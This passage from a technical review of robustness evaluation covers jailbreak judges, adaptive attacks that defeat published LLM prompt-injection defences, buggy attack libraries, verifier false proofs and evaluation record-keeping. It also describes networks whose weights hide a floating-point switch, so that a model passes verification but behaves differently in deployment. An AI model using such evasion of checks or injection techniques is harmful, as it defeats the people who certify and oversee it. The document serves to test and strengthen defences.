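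This affects the resilience gap, which is meant to measure a change in the models' behavior. Suppose 19.2% of replies were violations both with and without attack, and the judge made no mistakes on the ordinary prompts. The measured rates would be 19.2% without attack and 39.9% under attack, a gap of almost 21 points even though the models had behaved no worse. This is an extreme case, not an estimate, but the published averages can't rule it out. MLCommons now recommends checking the judge separately for each family of attacks, because average error rates can hide blind spots.

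When the reported rate is low, people can read the flagged replies themselves. If the true rate were 1%, the better judge would flag about 29 of 1,000 replies. People should also read a random sample of the unflagged replies, since the judge may have missed some violations.

### Adaptive attacks on defences

The test prompts matter as much as the judge. Many developers test their defences with a fixed set of old jailbreaks, or with a general attack program not adapted to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Against two defences that add or repeat instructions around untrusted text, the success rate rose from as little as 1% with a fixed set of attacks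 to over 95% with adapted ones.

The team checked the successful attacks by hand, so judge errors don't explain this result. But the rates can't be used to rank the 12 defences, because the team mostly tested each one using the setup from its own paper.

The same happened with image classifiers, where defences that had stopped standard attacks failed against adaptive ones. A simple gradient program finds adversarial images better than any person can, but Nasr and colleagues report that skilled people still regularly outperform automated attacks on language models. In their contest with more than 500 participants, the participants succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. Automated attacks alone are therefore not the strongest available test of a defence. People's advantage may shrink as AI agents get better at devising attacks.

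Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a large computing budget to test whether each defence works at all. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a day of computing on rented hardware can break it. An operator may still value such a defence if most attackers would give up sooner, but a success rate reported without the attacker's budget doesn't show how much effort an attack takes.

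In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that measures this effort directly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four leading models under identical conditions by how much it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. This cost is an upper bound, since someone may find a cheaper attack. The attack success rates that developers report for their own models would be easier to interpret with the same details: who attacked, whether they adapted to the defence, how much they could spend, and how often the judge was wrong.

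## Checking that a tool's answer is right

Counterexamples are easy to check, but an attack's failure to find one and a verifier's report of a proof are harder to check, because both results depend on a large program working as intended. Mistakes in these programs often go unnoticed because they tend to make a model look more robust than it is, which is what its developers hoped to see.

### PGD code that discards counterexamples

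Pintor and colleagues found the same fault in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries, CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks. The code returned the last point of the search, even if an earlier point was a counterexample and the last one wasn't.

For example, suppose a model takes one number x between 0 and 1, and its margin is |x − 0.5| − 0.1, which is negative between 0.4 and 0.6. PGD starts at 0.05 with a step size of 0.2 and visits 0.25, 0.45, 0.65, 0.45, 0.65 and so on. Of these points, only 0.45 is a counterexample, so a program that returns the last point succeeds after six steps but fails after five.

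The fault can make a model look much more robust than it is. Pintor and colleagues repeated the original test of k-Winners-Take-All on 100 pictures and measured a robust accuracy of 67% under PGD. On 23 of the pictures, the search had passed through a counterexample but returned a point that wasn't one. Counting those successes would have lowered robust accuracy to about 44%. Fixing this fault along with other repairs, such as averaging the slopes and taking more steps, lowered robust accuracy to 9%.

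AutoAttack had a related fault. When it found no counterexample, it returned the original input. This is harmless in a direct attack, but some evaluators compute altered pictures on one model and then try them on another. These evaluators would be testing the second model partly on unaltered pictures.

The affected versions were CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. Later versions may still have the fault. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes keeping the best point as an improvement over many existing libraries, but doesn't name them. Users can test their own version by running the one-number example with five steps and no random start, and can avoid the problem by wrapping the attack in a short function that records the best point it visits.

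### Sabre and its one-line errors

Sabre is a defence that filters each input before an adversarially trained network classifies it. IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, accepted the Sabre paper for 2024. The paper claimed that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 succeeded only 11% of the time.

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) traced this result to one line of the evaluation code. During the attack, that line replaced the filter's slopes with those of a function that returns its input unchanged. Athalye and colleagues had proposed this approximation for operations without useful slopes, but Sabre's filter had useful slopes, and the approximation hid them from the attack. After Carlini changed the line, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%. On MNIST it fell below 5%, and to 0% when the attack used 100 PGD steps instead of 7.

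The developers then released three revised versions, and Carlini broke each with a similarly small change:

| Version | Why the standard attack failed | Carlini's change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A crude approximation hid the filter's slopes | Remove the approximation | 0% robust accuracy |
| Second | A new rounding step had slopes that pointed the wrong way | Approximate the rounding step | All attacks succeed on CIFAR-10, 21% on MNIST |
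| Third | Another rounding step made every slope zero | Skip this step while computing the attack | 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| Fourth | PGD moved away from counterexamples, for unknown reasons | Reverse the direction of the steps | 4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |

For the second version, Carlini had to train the CIFAR-10 network himself because the developers hadn't released one. Sabre's 21% on MNIST is also worse than the result for a simpler defence. An earlier study found that attacks succeed only 13% of the time when the defence just rounds every pixel to black or white, so the rest of Sabre seems to have made the model weaker.

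The published paper already contained results that no correct evaluation could produce. It reported about 93% accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every picture plain grey. On a speech dataset, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. Carlini gave the language model GPT-4 the 2019 guidelines and screenshots of the paper, and the model's output identified both problems.

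Sabre's comparison with other defences was wrong too. The paper reported about 30% accuracy for adversarial training on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, but the correct figure is around 90%. An evaluator who reproduces a well-known result before testing a new defence would notice an error of this size.

### The same attack in two libraries

Two programs that implement the same published attack can differ greatly in strength. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attack implementations on nine networks with the AttackBench benchmark, which gives every attack the same total budget of network runs and gradient calculations.

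For each network, AttackBench plots robust accuracy against the radius, with one curve per attack. The lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each radius forms the best-known curve. An attack's optimality score measures how close its curve is to the best-known curve, with 100% for a perfect match. AttackBench averages each attack's score over the networks.

Cinà and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, the AdvLib implementation of APGD, the main attack in AutoAttack, scored 90.9%, while the ART implementation scored 26%. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss, so the weaker implementation may contain no outright bug. A report that names only the attack therefore omits details that could change the result a lot. The scores are relative to the other attacks in the benchmark, so even an attack that scored 100% could miss some counterexamples.

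Some of the libraries also had ordinary bugs that made certain attacks crash under particular conditions or mix up the class numbering. An evaluation script that counts a crash as a failed attack will report the input as robust.

### Hidden counterexamples for testing verifiers

Showing that a verifier's proof is false is hard, because it usually takes a counterexample that someone else has found, and for hard queries there is often no known counterexample. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) solve this problem in *SoundnessBench* by training networks to contain counterexamples known only to the people who built the test.

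They start with random inputs and random labels. For each input that should get a counterexample, they choose a point near a corner of the perturbation set, where every input number has changed by at least 98% of the radius. They then train the network towards two goals:

- At the chosen point, a wrong class should win by a small margin, about 0.01. A larger margin would make the point easier for attacks to find.
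- At every point that PGD finds, the network should answer correctly. The training uses the points from the last 300 rounds, because correcting only the newest ones tended to undo earlier corrections.

Planted counterexamples were removed after training if AutoAttack or a very long PGD attack could find them. The PGD attack used 1,000 starts with 5,000 steps each, or five million steps per input. Neither attack found the remaining 206 hidden counterexamples, which are in 26 small networks. In the two networks examined closely, a hidden counterexample was on average less than 0.001 away from a correctly classified point, so the region of wrong answers is tiny.

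Three established verifiers reported proofs for inputs that had a hidden counterexample. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so on two networks that use average pooling, a layer that shrinks a picture by averaging small windows of it. When splitting ReLUs, both tools gave false proofs for all ten inputs with hidden counterexamples in these two networks. The 2023 version of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, gave 29 false proofs, 10 on a network with smooth activation functions and 19 on two small transformers. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave none, but neither could run on the transformers.

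The bug in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT was in auto_LiRPA, a library that both use to compute bounds. Its code treated each pooling window as starting where the previous one ended. The windows in the test networks were spaced differently, so the library computed bounds for the wrong function and gave no warning. The developers of auto_LiRPA have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how their program uses the optimiser Gurobi, but the cause remains unknown.

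α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT share a library, so agreement between them would have given an evaluator false confidence. A second verifier is a useful check only if it computes its bounds with different code.

Marabou's false proofs are also a reason to be cautious about competition results. In 2023, Marabou claimed proofs for every instance of the ViT benchmark, and the organisers later found these were unsound. ACT's 200 proofs on the same benchmark in 2026 may be correct, but ACT didn't take part in the competition's version of SoundnessBench, which might have exposed any error in its method.

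### Logic formulas with known answers

The known answers in SAT ReLU, another benchmark in the competition, come from 3-SAT puzzles. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned 100 random puzzles into ReLU networks with one hidden layer, much as Katz and colleagues did in their earlier hardness proof. Each network has a counterexample exactly when its puzzle has a solution, and half of the puzzles do.

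A network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so half of each network checks that every value is exactly 0 or 1. If one isn't, a second output rises above zero, and the property rejects the input.

The right answer is known for every SAT ReLU instance, so the benchmark can expose both false proofs and false counterexamples. In SoundnessBench, the right answer is certain only for inputs with a planted counterexample. But SAT ReLU contains only one simple type of network, so it could not have revealed the pooling bug. Four tools, including NeuralSAT, solved all 100 of its instances in 2026, although NeuralSAT gave wrong answers on other benchmarks.

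### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues list the number of "incorrect results (or missing CE)" for each tool in the regular track. "CE" means counterexample. The last column comes from their results for the individual benchmarks.

| Tool | Wrong or missing | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on SafeNLP, the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on SafeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
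| nnenum | 58 | 54 on SafeNLP, 4 on three other benchmarks |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shift, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | An image-generation benchmark |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These counts combine two errors with very different consequences. A user can detect a false counterexample by running the network once, but may never discover that a proof is false. Anyone considering NeuralSAT should therefore look up its 94 cases in the result files that the organisers publish for each instance, to see which errors they are.

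David Shriver, who developed Agate, explains that a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid, which contributed to the poor result. This fits most of Agate's penalties, such as those on SafeNLP, where it had 661 and the best tools found 662 counterexamples. But the bug can't explain all of them. On a benchmark of database and video-streaming networks, Agate had one penalty even though α,β-CROWN proved all 194 instances. The same counting shows that at least 14 of Agate's penalties across two other benchmarks were for instances that α,β-CROWN had proved. Unless α,β-CROWN was wrong, Agate reported counterexamples for these instances that don't exist.

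The five tools with no penalties were Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v. This is encouraging, particularly for Vibecheck, whose code a coding agent wrote, but the organisers can detect a false proof only if some tool submits a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN found the most counterexamples, and it found them for only about a third of the instances. No tool submitted a valid counterexample for any of the 484 instances in four of the benchmarks, so a false proof on any of those would have earned full points.

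### Counterexamples within the tolerance

Some disagreements between tools come from rounding. A verifier may compute a margin of −0.00002 at some point and report a counterexample, while another program computes +0.00003 at the same point. The competition used to accept counterexamples that slightly violated the conditions. A valid proof and a counterexample could then both count as correct, because the proof covered the original conditions and the counterexample met only the relaxed ones.

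In 2026 the organisers changed the rule. The input must now satisfy its conditions exactly. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and compare the outputs with the property:

- If the outputs satisfy the conditions exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof gets a penalty.
- If they satisfy the conditions only within 10⁻⁴, the counterexample still earns 10 points, but tools that claimed a proof get no penalty.
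- Otherwise, the counterexample is wrong.

In the example, the margin of +0.00003 falls into the middle group, so two tools with opposite answers would both get full points. This is a reasonable compromise for a contest, but an evaluator shouldn't count such an input as proven or broken. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds, so its answer near the boundary is reproducible but may not be mathematically correct.

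### Why a correct proof can fail on a real computer

Most proofs assume exact real numbers, but a deployed network usually uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits. Every operation rounds its result, so the order of operations can change the output.

Suppose a network computes its margin by adding four numbers:

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 − 0.5.

The exact answer is 0.5, so the network classifies the input correctly. But above 16,777,216, which is 2²⁴, 32-bit numbers are 2 apart. The computer can't store 16,777,217 and rounds it back to 16,777,216. Adding from left to right therefore gives

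(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 − 0.5 = 0 − 0.5 = −0.5,

and the network answers wrongly. If the program subtracts the two large numbers first, or uses 64-bit arithmetic, it gets 0.5.

Most users don't control the order in which numbers are added. A graphics card splits long sums among many processors and may add the parts in a different order from an ordinary processor. A software update can also change the order. Many deployed networks use 16-bit numbers to save time and memory, which makes the rounding errors thousands of times larger.

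The verifier also makes rounding errors, separate from the network's. If it computes a lower bound of 0.0000001 on the margin, the exact value of that bound may be negative, in which case the proof fails even if the network is assumed to compute in exact real arithmetic.

### Networks that exploit rounding

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to find such failures deliberately. They searched for inputs to a trained network where a complete verifier's robustness claim was false when the program ran. They also constructed networks whose architecture and weights made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

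In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic they run on and change their behaviour accordingly. For example, (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 1 in exact arithmetic and 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, so a network can multiply the result by a large weight and use it as a switch. The verifier then checks the network with the switch on, although users run it with the switch off. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to attacks of this kind.

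Such networks are a concern for anyone who certifies a model from an untrusted supplier, because the supplier can hide a switch in the weights and the model can still pass an honestly run verification. Unusually large weights would be a warning sign, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that every switch is so easy to see.

Rounding is much less of a risk for networks that developers train themselves. In 32-bit arithmetic, a single operation has a relative error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸. For a sum of 1,000 terms, the worst-case error is roughly 0.00006 times the sum of their absolute values, and the typical error is far smaller. Errors build up over the layers, but they would rarely overturn a margin like the cat picture's 0.9. They matter mostly when the smallest margin is close to zero.

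Verifiers often end up in that situation, however. Branch and bound stops improving a case as soon as its bound is positive, so a finished proof may rest on a bound barely above zero. A search for the largest certifiable radius also leads to the point where the smallest margin reaches zero, so the last digits of that radius mean little. For ordinary networks, though, the pooling bug probably illustrates the main danger better, because it required only a common layer with an unusual setting and no malicious weights.

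### Rounding in randomized smoothing

Rounding is also a problem for randomized smoothing. The theorem assumes that the base classifier sees the input plus exact Gaussian noise. A computer rounds this sum, and the original input affects which rounded values can occur. A base classifier could therefore, in principle, recognise the original input from the last digits of a noisy copy, however large the noise is.

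In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, Voráček and Hein (2022) give a simple example in which the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 although there is an adversarial example at a distance of 0.8. They also construct false certificates for CIFAR-10. These failures require a base classifier whose output depends on the last digits of its input, which normal training is unlikely to produce. For images, whose pixels have only 256 levels, Voráček and Hein describe a sound procedure that runs at about the same speed as the standard one and gives very similar certificates for the classifiers they tested.

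### Outward rounding and exact models of the arithmetic

A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors with outward rounding, which means rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The computed interval always contains the exact result, though it is slightly wider. The program needs control over how the hardware rounds, which is easier on an ordinary processor than on a graphics card. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only on an ordinary processor. PyRAT used a graphics card in the 2026 competition, so that claim doesn't automatically cover its results there.

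Outward rounding does not guarantee that the interval contains the deployed network's result. In the example, a verifier that uses 64-bit numbers calculates a margin within a tiny amount of 0.5, while the deployed program computes −0.5. If the verifier uses 32-bit numbers in the same order as the deployed program, it bounds the first sum between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. This puts the margin between −0.5 and 1.5, so the verifier correctly reports no proof. But this works only if the order is known, and Szász and colleagues argue that covering every possible order and precision is much harder computationally.

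A more thorough remedy is to verify the deployed program itself, including every rounding step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* takes this approach with networks written in C. On average, eight general software verifiers correctly solved only about 11% of its test problems and gave wrong answers on about 3%, even though the largest network had only 170,000 parameters.

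An easy compromise is to prove a stronger property by requiring a margin above 0.001, or another value larger than the expected rounding error, instead of a margin above 0. The evaluator only has to change one number in the property file. Some inputs will lose their certificates, and a remaining certificate can still be wrong if the rounding error is larger than estimated.

### Proofs that a small program can check

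Outward rounding doesn't protect against programming mistakes. To catch those, a verifier can output its proof for a second, much simpler program to check. The user then has to trust only the checker.

For linear constraints, such a proof is a short list of numbers. Take the toy network at ε = 1 in the case where both ReLUs are active. A counterexample would have to satisfy

2.5 − 2·x1 ≤ 0 and x1 ≤ 1.

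Adding twice the second inequality to the first cancels the x1 terms and leaves 2.5 ≤ 2, a contradiction. The multipliers 1 and 2 are the whole proof for this case. Such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution (Farkas' lemma). Finding them may take a long search, but a checker only has to multiply and add, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding.

A complete proof also lists the cases that the verifier split the query into, with multipliers for each. The checker confirms that the cases cover every combination of ReLU states. For the toy network, it would have to check the three cases from the branch-and-bound proof.

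Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added this method to Marabou. They report that it produced proofs for almost all of their collision-avoidance queries, with little extra running time. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the method's main limitation is that it works with only one verifier. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer address this in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* with a common format that several verifiers can write and one checker can read. The format records how a verifier divided the query by ReLU states.

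The work of checking a proof grows with the number of cases. If β-CROWN needs tens of thousands of cases to answer a query, the proof has tens of thousands of parts, and the checker has to go through them all. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Even a checked proof applies only to the network computed with exact real numbers and to the property as written in the file. Checking it would not reveal that the deployed program rounds differently or that someone entered the wrong radius.

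### A checking procedure

An evaluator can catch many of these faults with a few days of work:

1. **Test the tools on known answers.** The toy network has counterexamples at ε = 1.5, and a verifier should not prove it robust at 1.25 or above. Add cases from SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench that contain the same types of layers, with the same settings, as the network under test.
2. **Reproduce a known result.** Attack a public model whose robust accuracy is well established, using the same code and settings as in the evaluation. If the result is several points higher, the attack code is probably at fault.
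3. **Run every counterexample in the deployed program.** Check the answer, the distance from the original input and the allowed range of each value.
4. **Compare two implementations of the attack** on about 100 inputs. Look at each input where only one succeeds, and make sure the script doesn't count crashes as failed attacks.
5. **Attack the inputs that the verifier has proved.** A single valid counterexample refutes a proof, and the attack should run for longer than usual.
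6. **Compare sampled values with the verifier's limits.** Run random points from the perturbation set through the network and check that each value inside it lies within the computed limits. ACT has a check of this type built in. Violations larger than rounding error point to a bug in the bounds.
7. **Repeat some of the proofs with a second verifier** that has its own code for computing bounds. PyRAT and α,β-CROWN are one such pair.
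8. **Measure the effect of rounding.** Run the same inputs through the deployed program and through the verifier's version of the network, and note the largest difference in the margin. Then repeat the proofs with a required margin several times that large, and treat any input that fails as undecided.

If a check exposes a bug, the evaluator should rerun every query that used the faulty code, including those whose answers looked plausible. A bug report is more useful if it includes a small example that triggers the bug. Zhou and colleagues mention DelBugV, a tool that reduces a network to a much smaller one that still triggers the same error.

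## Keeping an evaluation repeatable

An evaluator can rerun queries after a bug fix only if the network, the property file and the repaired tool still work together. Definitions of robustness describe the network as a mathematical function and leave out this software. A correct proof about that function stays correct even if the verifier is no longer available, but without it nobody can repeat the proof or extend it to a larger radius. Retraining changes the function, so every new version of a network needs new proofs.

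A robust accuracy measured with an old attack remains a valid upper bound for the same network, but newer attacks may find counterexamples that the old one missed. A leaderboard stores the old figure and often the network's weights. To add another network five years later, the leaderboard's maintainers also need AutoAttack to run on the then-current version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework.

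Research code can stop working quickly. The AutoAdvExBench team could not run most of the published defences it tried, often because the code depended on outdated software. A stored copy of the old software is enough to repeat an old evaluation, but testing a new model against current attacks requires maintained software.

### Has earlier work ignored the tools?

In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) claim that earlier work mostly treats robustness as a property "to be analyzed or certified", and not as a software capability that has to keep up with models and libraries. They also claim that, to their knowledge, nobody had systematically studied how developers maintain robustness tools and how long the projects last.

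The broad claim fits the theory well, since local robustness, the smoothing theorem and the Lipschitz bound are all statements about a function. It also fits some work by software engineers. The survey *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) points out that faults can come from the code as well as from the training data, but it treats robustness as something to measure on the trained model. It criticises verifiers such as Reluplex for handling only small networks, which is a limit of the method and not of how the software is maintained.

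In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro et al. (2025) treat verification partly as a software problem. In outlining current practice, they distinguish the original implementation of a network from a second, "verifier friendly" one, and the property used in training from the formal property given to the verifier. Somebody has to write and maintain a program for each conversion between them.

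The verification competition has worked on repeatability for years, through its shared file formats and now through its evaluation platform. Ladner and colleagues describe how the platform runs a tool inside a Docker container, which packages a program with the libraries it needs. Every team must also supply scripts that automatically install its tool, including any licences. The competition report gives the exact code version for twelve of the thirteen tools. For α,β-CROWN, it links to a separate copy kept only for reproducing the competition results, and the developers ask people to use the main version for everything else.

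The broad claim therefore goes too far, at least for verifiers. The narrower one holds up better, because the competition only checks once a year whether the entered tools run, and doesn't follow a tool whose team stops entering. Marabou, for example, competed in earlier years but not in 2026, so the 2026 results don't show whether it still works with current libraries. Owotogbe and colleagues say the work most closely related to theirs is a 2025 study of how developers maintain fairness tools, which look for bias in models. For robustness tools, they cite a 2025 comparison of eleven toolboxes by Avinash Agarwal and Manisha Nene, which looked at community support and popularity, but only at one point in time.

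### Twenty-eight repositories

Owotogbe and colleagues started from the eleven toolboxes in that comparison. They took 43 search terms from the tools' documentation and code and searched GitHub, a code-hosting website, for each one. For each term they kept up to ten Python projects with the most stars (user bookmarks) and up to ten results from a search of the code itself. This gave 334 new candidates. They kept the 17 that were public, reusable, documented, under an open-source licence and meant for assessing robustness, which made 28 tools with the original eleven.

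This procedure favours well-known projects, which are probably better maintained than obscure ones, so the study may overestimate the share of maintained tools. Leaving out new tools with few stars would have the opposite effect. The sample also consists mostly of attack libraries and includes none of the verifiers from the 2026 competition, so its results are little evidence of how well developers maintain those verifiers.

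The researchers sorted the projects by a simple rule. A tool counts as active if its main code received at least one commit, a recorded change, in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. On that date five tools were active, 22 were inactive, and the owner of one had archived it, which makes the code read-only. The table shows the five active tools, the archived one and four well-known inactive ones:

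| Tool | Status | First commit | Last commit | Contributors | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | Active | 2017 | 2025 | 109 | 5,784 |
| SecML-Malware | Active | 2019 | 2025 | 6 | 242 |
| SecML-Torch | Active | 2023 | 2025 | 10 | 102 |
| LLMart | Active | 2024 | 2025 | 4 | 44 |
| ASTRA-RL | Active | 2025 | 2025 | 7 | 25 |
| CleverHans | Inactive | 2016 | 2023 | 108 | 6,402 |
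| Foolbox | Inactive | 2017 | 2024 | 32 | 2,936 |
| Torchattacks | Inactive | 2019 | 2023 | 16 | 2,135 |
| AutoAttack | Inactive | 2020 | 2023 | 15 | 733 |
| PromptBench | Archived | 2023 | 2024 | 14 | 2,771 |

CleverHans has the most stars of all 28 tools but is inactive, so popularity is a poor guide to current maintenance. Inactivity can also leave faults uncorrected. The study lists CleverHans at version 4.0.0, whose PGD code discards counterexamples it has already found. A later commit may have corrected the fault without a new version number, but a user who installs 4.0.0 today should test for it.

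ART has support that most of the others lack. IBM handed it to a foundation for open-source AI projects in 2020, and it has more contributors than any other tool in the study. The two SecML tools come from the same research group, so the five active projects depend on only four groups.

### How long a tool stays active

Five of the 28 tools were active, but this count doesn't show how long a tool lasts, because the tools differ in age. ASTRA-RL was less than two years old, so nobody could yet know whether it would stay active for five years. The researchers therefore used the Kaplan-Meier estimate, a method from medical statistics that counts each tool for as long as they could observe it.

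Suppose a study follows five tools. Three become inactive, at ages one, two and four years. The other two are still active when the study ends, at ages three and six. After one year, four of the five tools are left, or 80%. At two years, one of the remaining four becomes inactive, which leaves 80% × 3/4 = 60%. The three-year-old tool then drops out of the calculation without counting as a failure. At four years, one of the remaining two becomes inactive, which leaves 60% × 1/2 = 30%. Counting the three-year-old tool as a failure would have given 20%, and ignoring it would have given 25%.

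Owotogbe and colleagues applied this to the 27 tools that weren't archived, counting each tool as active from its first commit until 180 days after its last one. They estimated that 92.44% of tools are still active after one year, half after 40.63 months (about 3.4 years), and 30.42% after five years. By this estimate, a new tool chosen for a five-year project has less than a one-in-three chance of still receiving changes at the end.

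The paper also gives a second set of estimates without explaining the difference: a median of 34.7 months, 85.7% after one year and 25.5% after five. The two medians differ by almost exactly 180 days, so the second set probably treats a tool's lifetime as ending at its last commit. The second set probably also includes the archived tool, since 85.7% is 24 out of 28. The practical conclusion is much the same, and both five-year figures are rough because few tools have been observed for that long.

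### What a quiet repository means

A finished tool may need no commits. RobustBench, for example, depends on AutoAttack staying the same, because a change to AutoAttack's default settings would make old and new results incomparable. The rule also counts a tool as active if someone has only corrected a spelling mistake. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge this and don't call the 22 inactive tools abandoned.

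The number of tools counted as active also depends on the cut-off. Eleven of the 28 tools received their last commit in 2025, but six of those commits came before the 180-day window began on 25 July. A one-year window could have more than doubled the number of active tools.

The study found that active tools had more commits and contributors than inactive ones, but this follows largely from defining "active" by commits. The difference in resolved user reports is more informative. Over two years, the median was 16 for active tools and 0 for inactive ones. However, only five tools are active, and ART differs so much from the other four that averages over the group mean little.

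Keeping a tool compatible is a large part of the work. The researchers searched the projects' reports and proposed changes for terms related to maintenance, and found 320 that mentioned an API, the set of commands through which one program uses another. Of those that developers had closed, half took less than five days, but a few took so long that the average was 54 days. Requests about backward compatibility took a median of almost 33 days, though only 15 had been closed. These are waiting times, not hours worked.

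Testing whether a tool still gives right answers is more useful to an evaluator than counting its commits. An inactive tool that passes such tests with the current framework is a safer choice than an active one that fails them. The toy network works well as a test case. After every update of the tool or its framework, a script can check that PGD with several random starts finds a counterexample at ε = 1.5 and that the verifier doesn't claim to prove robustness there.

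### Vibecheck

Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, raises the question of whether AI coding assistants will make verifiers easy to write and maintain. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, call it "vibe-coded", meaning that a language model wrote most of the code. In a description reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, they say they built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model.

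Most of the methods in Vibecheck were already published. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and slopes optimised as in α-CROWN. The developers describe only its branch-and-bound solver for graphics cards as "maybe new". The tool came close to the winner in the main track with no penalties, and scored 574 of 600 points in the extended track. Two people with a coding assistant can therefore turn mostly known methods into a competitive verifier in two months.

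However, Wehbe and Bak aren't typical users. Bak wrote an earlier verifier, nnenum, and helps to organise the competition. He could recognise an unsound bound or a suspicious result that someone new to the field might miss. The pair also had thousands of public queries to test against, many from earlier competitions. A developer who needs a verifier for a new kind of network or property may not have such a collection.

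The result is also not a fair comparison between human and machine programmers. Wehbe and Bak entered nnenum too, with Eli Pregerson. It came eleventh, but it ran without a graphics card and took part in only half as many benchmarks.

The published description gives the calendar time but not the hours of work, the language model fees or the cost of the graphics cards, so it doesn't establish what a verifier of this kind costs. Vibecheck may also depend on commercial software. The developers' description names Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, but the competition's overview table lists no external licence for Vibecheck.

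Two months of development is not much evidence of how well a project will be maintained, and the 180-day rule counts any project that young as active. Better evidence will come when a library changes, or when a user reports a false proof and somebody has to find the error in code that a language model wrote. The same model may make such repairs easy, or it may introduce new errors in the process.

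Rewriting software can make it perform worse. Researchers at Vanderbilt University reimplemented NNV, which runs in the commercial system MATLAB, as a Python tool called n2v to make it easier to adopt. In the main track of the 2026 competition, n2v solved about 16% fewer instances than NNV. If coding assistants make rewriting easier, collections of queries with known answers will become more valuable, because developers can use them to check whether a new version has lost anything.

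### The evaluation record

A record such as "PGD from ART, radius 8/255" could describe many different evaluations. To make an evaluation repeatable, the evaluator has to specify everything that could change the result. Evaluators usually identify a file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, so changing a single weight in a network file changes its hash. A commit identifier does the same for a tool's source code.

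The table shows a record filled in for one run from the 2026 competition, NNV on the first ACAS Xu instance. The values come from the competition's report. "Add" marks what an evaluator should take from the files and logs.

| Item | Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ONNX file named in the instance; add its hash | A retrained or converted network is a different function |
| Property | VNN-LIB file named in the instance; add its version and hash | A different radius or input scale changes the question |
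| Tool | NNV, commit 376568b449535a779f751dd2def774a0ed94ead8 | Bug fixes can change answers |
| Settings | Chosen by the developers for this benchmark; add the script | Another starting method may run out of time |
| Frameworks | MATLAB, add its version; for checking counterexamples, Python 3.12, ONNX 1.21.0 and ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 | New versions can compute or round differently |
| Hardware | 32 virtual processors, 128 GB of memory, A10G graphics card with 24 GB | Affects speed and rounding |
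| Seed | Add the seed for the initial search | Other samples may find a counterexample |
| Time limit | 116 seconds, adjusted for startup time | A shorter limit leaves more queries open |
| Raw result | Solved in 98.3 seconds; add the answer, the log and any counterexample | Others can check it without a new run |
| Date | July 2026; add the date of the tool's last commit | Shows how current the tool was |

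NNV used 98.3 seconds of its 116-second limit, so on a computer a fifth slower the same query would probably have timed out. Someone who repeated the run on such a machine might suspect an error in the published result, unless the record listed the hardware and the time limit. The nnenum run needed only about a second, so its answer depends much less on the machine.

The seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices. It affects both NNV, which starts by testing a fixed number of sample inputs, and attacks, which use random starts. On the toy network at ε = 1.5, a single random start misses the counterexamples a quarter of the time. Two evaluators with the same code and settings but different seeds could therefore report robust accuracies of 0% and 100% on that one input. Recording the seed makes the result repeatable but no more accurate, so an attack should still use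 several starts.

Raw results should include the result for every input, not just the overall percentage. When the developers of auto_LiRPA fixed a bug in average pooling, users with complete records could find the proofs that depended on the faulty code and repeat only those, while users who had kept only a certified accuracy had to repeat every proof. Results for each input also let a later evaluator check whether two models fail on the same images.

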